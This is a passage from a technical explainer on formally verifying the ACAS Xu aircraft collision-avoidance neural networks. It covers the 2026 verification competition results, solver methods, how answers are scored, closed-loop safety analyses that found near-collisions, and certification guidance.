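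Ladner and colleagues include several programs that split inputs. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA List, splits them for small networks. It represents sets of values as zonotopes, in which every value is a constant plus multiples of shared terms between −1 and 1. Like ReluVal's formulas, zonotopes record that two values depend on the same input. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, also uses zonotopes and splits inputs and ReLUs together.

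### Fast bounds on a GPU

α,β-CROWN, led by a team at the University of Illinois, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line is the top side of the triangle relaxation. The lower line is h ≥ αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The program substitutes these lines backwards through the layers until the score depends only on the inputs. It can then read off the extreme value over the box, without a linear-programming solver.

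The choice of α matters. For the absolute-value network with x between −0.4 and 0.4, the lower lines give

y ≥ α₁x − α₂x = (α₁ − α₂)x.

Setting α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 only shows that y is at least −0.4, while setting α₁ = α₂ shows that y is at least 0, which is the true minimum. α,β-CROWN adjusts all the αs step by step to improve the bound, much as training adjusts a network's weights.

The β handles case splits. If a branch assumes the first ReLU is active, then x ≥ 0, so subtracting βx from a lower limit on y leaves a valid lower limit for every β ≥ 0. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, the limit becomes x − βx. Increasing β from 0 to 1 raises the limit's smallest value over the original box from −0.4 to 0. The program can therefore use the assumption without adding a constraint to a linear program.

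Almost all of this work is matrix multiplication, which a GPU can do for many branches at once. The simplex method is harder to run this way because each pivot depends on the previous one. The bounds are often looser than those from a linear program, so a query may need more branches, but each branch takes much less computation.

These later solvers still use branch and bound, as Reluplex does. α,β-CROWN can branch on ReLUs or inputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the α,β-CROWN team's description of a further step that removes the parts of a branch that cannot contain a counterexample. In one application, verifying controllers for moving systems, this step reduced the total running time by more than half.

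### Conflicts, integers and linear regions

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, resembles an SMT solver more closely than the other current leading programs do. It assigns ReLUs to their active or inactive cases and learns from contradictions. It differs from Reluplex mainly in using relaxations of the network to rule out assignments.

Mixed-integer programming has also improved since the comparison of 2017, mainly because good bounds replace the very large constant M. If the input of a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, one variable b that can be 0 or 1 is enough:

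- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·b
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − b)

For the toy network with x between 0.45 and 0.55, l is −1 and u is 1. At z = −0.2, h can reach at most 0.4 when b is fractional, the same limit as the triangle's. With M = 1,000 in place of u and −l, h could reach almost 500. ReLUs that the bounds fix need no such variable. α,β-CROWN uses this method for some smaller networks, after computing tight bounds. Marabou 2.0 can also pass a query to Gurobi, because its developers found that Gurobi and their own solver do well on different queries.

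Another approach, used by nnenum from Stony Brook University, is to follow the network's linear regions. nnenum sends the whole input box through the network one layer at a time. Where a ReLU switches between active and inactive within the set, it splits the set in two and continues with each piece. At the end, the scores in each piece are given by a linear formula, and a linear program can determine whether the piece contains a counterexample. To avoid unnecessary splits, nnenum first tries overapproximations of the set. Its worst case is as bad as that of any other exact method, but a small box with five inputs usually crosses few regions.

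### The competition of 2026

VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. Its ACAS Xu test set consists of properties φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks and φ5 to φ10 on one network each, 186 queries in total. Each query has a limit of 116 seconds, which keeps the whole test within six hours. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) already used the same set and limit.

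The organisers run every program themselves on rented machines of equal cost. In 2026, ten of the 13 programs used a machine with 32 virtual processors and a GPU with 24 GB of memory. SuperSimple, nnenum and SobolBox used one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU. Programs gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. The table shows the results of nine programs.

| Program | Method | UNSAT | SAT | Solved | Penalties |
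|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, branch and bound | 139 | 47 | 186 | 0 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound | 139 | 47 | 186 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | several kinds of bounds, branch and bound | 139 | 47 | 186 | 0 |
| CORA | zonotopes, input and ReLU splitting | 137 | 47 | 184 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | conflict-driven search | 139 | 44 | 183 | 0 |
| nnenum | linear regions | 139 | 44 | 183 | 1 |
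| ACT | branch and bound | 132 | 46 | 178 | 3 |
| SobolBox | sampling | 115 | 42 | 157 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | linear bounds without splitting | 54 | 38 | 92 | 0 |

Bright solved 179 queries, NNV 177 and n2v 118, all without a penalty. Agate solved 85 and received 46 penalties, which its developer attributes to a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid.

SuperSimple, a baseline, looks for a counterexample by moving the input in the direction that brings it closest to a violation, then tries to prove the property with linear bounds like those of α,β-CROWN. It never splits the problem into cases. It found 38 of the 47 counterexamples but only 54 of the 139 proofs, so on these networks, searching through cases mainly helps to prove properties.

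NeuralSAT found every proof and missed only three counterexamples, each of which α,β-CROWN found in less than a second. A better quick search for counterexamples might find these three without any change to NeuralSAT's conflict-driven part.

A GPU isn't always an advantage on networks this small. On many of the easy queries, nnenum finished in less than half a second without one, faster than the three programs that solved everything. On two of the harder queries it needed more than a minute, while PyRAT needed about two seconds. (These times leave out the start-up, which takes α,β-CROWN 5.6 seconds and PyRAT 7.5.)

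### Old questions, new answers

The competition's results also settle queries that Reluplex could not. The list of results only numbers the queries, but it closely fits the natural order: φ1 on 45 networks, then φ2 on 45, and so on. In that order:

- φ1 holds on all 45 networks, including the four on which Reluplex timed out.
- φ2 fails on 39 networks and holds on 6.
- φ3 and φ4 each fail on three networks, which are the three that the 2017 tests left out.
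- φ7, the other timeout of 2017, fails. Somewhere in its input space, the network for τ = 100 seconds and a previous advisory of clear of conflict advises a strong turn.

PyRAT proved φ1 for all 45 networks in a total of just over a minute, whereas Reluplex spent about 110 hours on 41 of them. The speedup reflects better hardware as well as better methods, since PyRAT ran nine years later on a machine with a GPU.

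Reluplex reported that φ2 fails on 35 of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tested for it, but the 2026 results show it failing on only 34. Several programs proved φ2 for both of the other networks. The difference could be due to a rounding error in 2017, a tie between scores, or a small change in the input limits.

The test set contains no δ-local robustness queries, so it only indirectly indicates how long they would take now. In rescaled units, the region of φ1 and φ2 is 0.08 wide in distance, 1 in each angle and 0.05 in each speed. Its volume is 0.0002, compared with 0.00032 for a robustness box with δ = 0.1. PyRAT took at most about 25 seconds for any query on that region. If each of the four queries for a robustness box took that long, the 3,125 boxes covering one network's input space would take less than four days, compared with about 257 days at 2017 speeds. This estimate is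 rough because the boxes have a different shape and many would contain a border between advisories.

Two new test sets from 2026 use the same family of networks but need a query format that can refer to several networks, or to one network several times. In one, called "isomorphic", α,β-CROWN solved all 50 queries, 46 of them with UNSAT answers, and PyRAT solved 40. The time limit averaged about 100 seconds. Checking global robustness also involves comparing two copies of a network, so these results make it look more achievable than it did in 2017, but they don't show that it is feasible over the whole input space.

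### What counts as a correct answer

The organisers check SAT answers by running the network on the counterexample. Earlier rounds accepted an input that violated the property only within a tolerance, so one program could prove a property, another could return a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input must satisfy its limits exactly. If the outputs fall short of violating the property by no more than 10⁻⁴, the answer still earns points, but the organisers can't use it to penalise a program that returned UNSAT.

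Nobody checks UNSAT answers in this way. They count as correct unless some program finds a valid counterexample, so a program can earn points for an UNSAT answer it has not proved. SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the extreme outputs and returns UNSAT if it finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that this does not prove that no violation exists. SobolBox still received full points for 115 UNSAT answers on the ACAS Xu networks and no penalty.

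For these 186 queries, agreement between solvers is better evidence. Several programs with different methods reached the same 139 UNSAT answers, and none of the others found a valid counterexample. Such an answer would be wrong only if all of those programs made the same mistake. Vibecheck is unusual because its two developers had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write it over two months. It received no penalty in the regular part of the competition, but this does not prove that the program is sound.

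Success on ACAS Xu is also weak evidence that a solver is sound on other networks. NeuralSAT received no penalties on ACAS Xu but 94 on other test sets, 86 of them on networks that classify sentences. α,β-CROWN received one penalty, on a test set with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

### SMT solvers and larger networks

Marabou came second overall in the 2023 competition and first among the programs that ran without a GPU. It did not enter in 2025 or 2026, so its current rank is unknown. NeuralSAT, which is built like an SMT solver, came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026. The difference between it and the winner is small on ACAS Xu and larger on big image networks.

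| Test set | Weights and constants per network | Queries | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 183 | 186 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 | 137 | 119 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 | 136 | 110 |
| VGGNet16 images | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 15 | 15 |

The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet test sets and removed queries that its basic method could solve. Teams may also adjust their programs to each test set, while NeuralSAT runs with the same settings on all of them. These choices affect the size of the gap, but the overall ranking is consistent with the organisers' conclusion that the best programs combine linear bounds on a GPU with branch and bound.

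SMT-based tools thus no longer lead on either the ACAS Xu networks or larger ones. Marabou is still useful when someone has to check an UNSAT answer independently, because it can produce proofs. The competition does not require proofs, though Ladner and colleagues name requiring them as a longer-term goal. For now, a user who wants both speed and proofs can search for counterexamples with a faster program first, then run Marabou, which can take hours, only on the queries that appear to be UNSAT.

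## What a robust advisory says about the safety of the aircraft

Every query so far concerns a single run of a network. In flight, the system runs once a second, often for a minute or more, and the aircraft move in between. It is easy to confuse three claims:

- The advisory is stable: small changes in the inputs do not alter it.
- The advisory is right: it is the one that the lookup table or an expert would choose.
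- Following the advisories keeps the aircraft apart.

δ-local robustness establishes only stability. A network that returned the same five scores for every input, with clear of conflict always the lowest, would be both locally and globally robust, but it would never prevent a collision.

Agreement with the table doesn't guarantee safety either. In simulation, the table led to about as many near-collisions as the networks did, so even a network that matched it everywhere would allow some.

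### Switching between networks

A robustness proof for one network assumes that τ and the previous advisory stay the same, but both can change from one second to the next. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes an encounter in which τ counts down from 75 seconds to 0 and the system selects the network with the nearest value of τ. The advisory changes only twice, from clear of conflict to weak right at τ = 70 and then to strong right at τ = 7. Both changes coincide with a switch to the network for the next lower τ. The switches may not have caused the changes, because the other inputs also changed during those seconds, and five other switches of this kind left the advisory the same.

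If we know which advisory should apply around a point, we can check each network that the system might select with the usual four queries. To check whether two networks agree throughout a region that contains several advisories, we have to encode both in the same query. The encoding resembles the one for global robustness, except that the two networks have different weights and share their five inputs. The query has 600 ReLUs, 610 linear equations and 1,215 variables. The networks disagree if advisory i has the lowest score in the first and a different advisory j has the lowest score in the second, so there are 20 pairs (i, j) to check.

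A useful property to check is that neighbouring networks, which have adjacent values of τ and the same previous advisory, never advise turns in opposite directions for the same input. This is more useful than requiring complete agreement, which would be too strict because the right advisory depends on τ. Each pair of networks has eight pairs of opposing advisories to rule out. With nine values of τ and five previous advisories, there are 40 pairs of neighbouring networks and so 320 queries.

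The previous advisory creates a different problem, because each output helps select the next network. Suppose the network for "previous advisory weak right" always advises strong right, and the one for "previous advisory strong right" always advises weak right. Both networks are perfectly robust, but the advisory changes every second. In another of Bak and Tran's encounters, the system similarly alternates between strong right and weak right for four seconds.

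### Adding the motion of the aircraft

To prove that the advisories prevent collisions, we have to follow the whole loop: the system gives an advisory, the aircraft responds, and the new positions determine the next advisory. Katz and colleagues left this for later work. Three studies have analysed such loops, each for a different system:

- Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, examined the table of the vertical version of ACAS X.
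- Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, examined networks for two simplified systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS.
- Bak and Tran examined the 45 ACAS Xu networks.

All three look for a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and also lose vertical separation. Their assumptions differ:

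| | Jeannin and colleagues | Julian and Kochenderfer | Bak and Tran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder | constant velocity | level flight (VerticalCAS) or a limited turn rate (HorizontalCAS) | straight flight at constant speed |
| Response to advisories | delay of up to 5 s, then at least a minimum acceleration | immediate, within set limits; a 3 s delay tested on VerticalCAS | immediate and exact |
| Sensor error | none | none; a 5% position error tested on HorizontalCAS | none |

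### Safe regions for the vertical table

Jeannin and colleagues model an encounter as a hybrid system, which combines discrete decisions (the advisories) with continuous motion. For each advisory, they derive the positions and speeds from which following it can't lead to a near-collision. They prove the result with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems.

Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, which is 25 feet per second. The model requires an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. The slowest permitted response reaches the required rate after 3.1 seconds, and after 20 seconds the aircraft has climbed about 460 feet. Any other permitted response takes it higher, so an intruder passing at the original altitude at that moment is safely below. If the pilot flies level for 5 seconds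 before responding, the aircraft climbs only about 335 feet in the same 20 seconds. The actual model also allows the pilot to accelerate the wrong way during the delay.

Jeannin and colleagues then compared these regions with the advisories at 648 billion states in a development version of the table. They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the safety condition but another advisory met it. When the pilot had to follow the first advisory forever, about 15 billion of the 196 billion states without a previous advisory were counterexamples. This test is too strict, since ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later. When they allowed for a later correction, between 32 million and 899 million of the 648 billion states were counterexamples, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations.

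Not every counterexample is dangerous, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary for safety. But some reveal poor advice. In one, ownship is climbing towards a descending intruder 600 feet above it and would pass safely if it kept climbing, but the table advises it not to climb. If the pilot levels off and no correction follows, the aircraft nearly collide. The ACAS X team had found the same behaviour in simulations and was already working on it.

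The regions do not depend on how a system computes its advisories, so the same method could test a network. But these regions are for climbs and descents, while the 45 networks advise turns. The comparison also covers only the grid points of the table, not the interpolated scores between them. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) later applied hybrid games to the verification of ACAS X.

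### Following every possible advisory forwards

Julian and Kochenderfer call single-step properties such as those in the Reluplex paper "sanity checks", because they say nothing about how an encounter develops. Their own method uses a network verifier as one part of a larger calculation:

1. Divide the input space into small cells and use ReluVal to find every advisory that the network can give in each cell.
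2. Start with all the cells in which an encounter can begin.
3. For each of these cells and each of its possible advisories, calculate which cells the aircraft can reach one second later.
4. Repeat until a near-collision becomes reachable or the set of reachable cells stops changing.

The first step is nearly the same as a robustness query. If a cell has only one possible advisory, the calculation follows only one response. If it has several, the method assumes that any of them could occur anywhere in the cell, which adds encounters that could not happen. These extra encounters can cause a false "unsafe" result, but a "safe" result is still a proof.

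The 40 HorizontalCAS networks are built for fixed speeds of 200 feet per second for ownship and 185 for the intruder. Julian and Kochenderfer trained versions that take the intruder's position as x and y coordinates. Their analysis used 74.1 million cells and 14.8 billion ReluVal queries, which took 227 processor-hours. They proved that the aircraft always stay at least 1,046 feet apart if turns are exact and the intruder flies straight.

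Slightly widening the proof's limits on turn rates made a near-collision reachable. After Julian and Kochenderfer retrained the networks to alert more often, the proof worked for turn rates that were off by up to 0.2 degrees per second. It failed in initial tests when both aircraft had the same speed.

It also failed with a position error of 5% of the distance. To model this error, they enlarged each cell before finding the possible advisories, much as δ enlarges the box in a robustness query. Many of the enlarged cells then allowed both strong left and strong right, so the turn could reverse repeatedly in the model until the aircraft met. Greater robustness would have helped directly here, because fewer cells would have allowed both turns.

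VerticalCAS tolerated larger deviations, up to 5 feet per second squared from the expected acceleration. But a pilot delay of three seconds made near-collisions reachable. The pilot might start following an old advisory just as the system reversed it, then follow the new one too late. Julian and Kochenderfer restored the guarantee by adding a rule outside the network that blocks a second reversal.

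### Working backwards from a collision

For the 45 ACAS Xu networks, the question was still open in 2020, when *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted the lack of a proof that no collision can happen. Bak and Tran tried to supply one for the full range of speeds. Their method needs no solver for the networks. They round the state of the encounter to a grid before each run, so that a network has only finitely many possible inputs, and work backwards:

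1. Divide all near-collisions into small sets, 1,267,200 in the first attempt.
2. For each set, calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier, given the last advisory.
3. Run the networks on the rounded states and keep those for which they really give that advisory.
4. Repeat until no states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

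If no states remain for any of the sets, the rounded system is safe. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a near-collision. Bak and Tran then replay the encounter with the original networks, without rounding. If the replayed encounter is safe, they refine the grid and try again.

The first attempt usually found a near-collision within a minute, and the replay confirmed it. They describe four cases in detail, with speeds in feet per second:

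| Ownship | Intruder | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | the system advises a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but ownship is too slow |
| 114 | 1,100 | ownship turns back into the path of an intruder approaching from behind |
| 964 | 1,198 | ownship keeps turning right until the aircraft meet |
| 111 | 390 | the advisory switches from weak left to strong right shortly before the near-collision |

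In the second case, the advisories cause the near-collision. We can calculate from the published starting positions and speeds that the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if both had flown straight. Instead, the system advises weak right for more than 45 seconds, then mostly strong right, and the distance falls to 254 feet. The advisory is wrong even though it is steady for most of the encounter.

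In the third case, straight flight would also have been safe. The aircraft would have passed about 4,700 feet apart, about 36 seconds before they lost vertical separation.

In the fourth case, the advisory switches just as the angle input θ jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the intruder has hardly moved. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause. A robustness check could have looked for such a switch only if it included a second box at the other end of the angle range.

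### What the collisions mean for the earlier proofs

Bak and Tran's findings and the proofs by Katz and colleagues concern the same family of 45 networks, but they do not contradict each other. φ3 and φ4 rule out only the advisory "clear of conflict", and the last advisories in all four encounters are turns. Each of the other properties also restricts a single advisory in a limited region. A network can satisfy all the properties and still guide an aircraft into a collision over a minute of turns, each of which the properties permit.

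The counterexamples are stronger because the near-collisions occur even under idealised assumptions, with no sensor errors, no slow responses and an intruder that does not manoeuvre. Relaxing these assumptions would only add more ways for an encounter to go wrong.

The four encounters don't show how often near-collisions would happen in service. Bak and Tran also ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters across the full range of speeds. A batch averaged about 17 near-collisions at equal altitude and 0.07 with changing altitude. But real encounters are not spread evenly over all speeds, and an aircraft at 68 knots rarely has one at 650 knots behind it. Bak and Tran also did not replay the four encounters with the lookup table, so the fault could lie in the networks' approximation or in the table itself.

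Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system has no near-collision for a narrower range of speeds, with ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof applies to networks with rounded inputs, not to the original networks. The analysis also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second, and two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet per second can cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone between two checks. Bak and Tran chose this simplification and mention that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

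### Formal proofs as evidence for certification

Aviation authorities already accept formal proofs for conventional software. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the software standard DO-178C, allows such proofs to replace some tests if the applicant can justify that the method is sound. Rounding errors in a solver can make it unsound, so they would matter to a certification authority too if the solver were used to verify a neural network.

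Guidance for learned components is less settled. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which treats formal methods as a possible way to show that a trained model is stable. The FAA published a roadmap for assuring the safety of AI the same year. Neither document is binding. In 2025, the standards groups SAE G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114 were still drafting a joint standard for developing and certifying learned components.

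Bak and Tran suggest that their rounding step could make certification easier. A network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table, so a program can check every entry by running the network, whatever its size or activation functions. However, rounding usually reduces performance slightly, and the number of entries grows quickly with each additional input.
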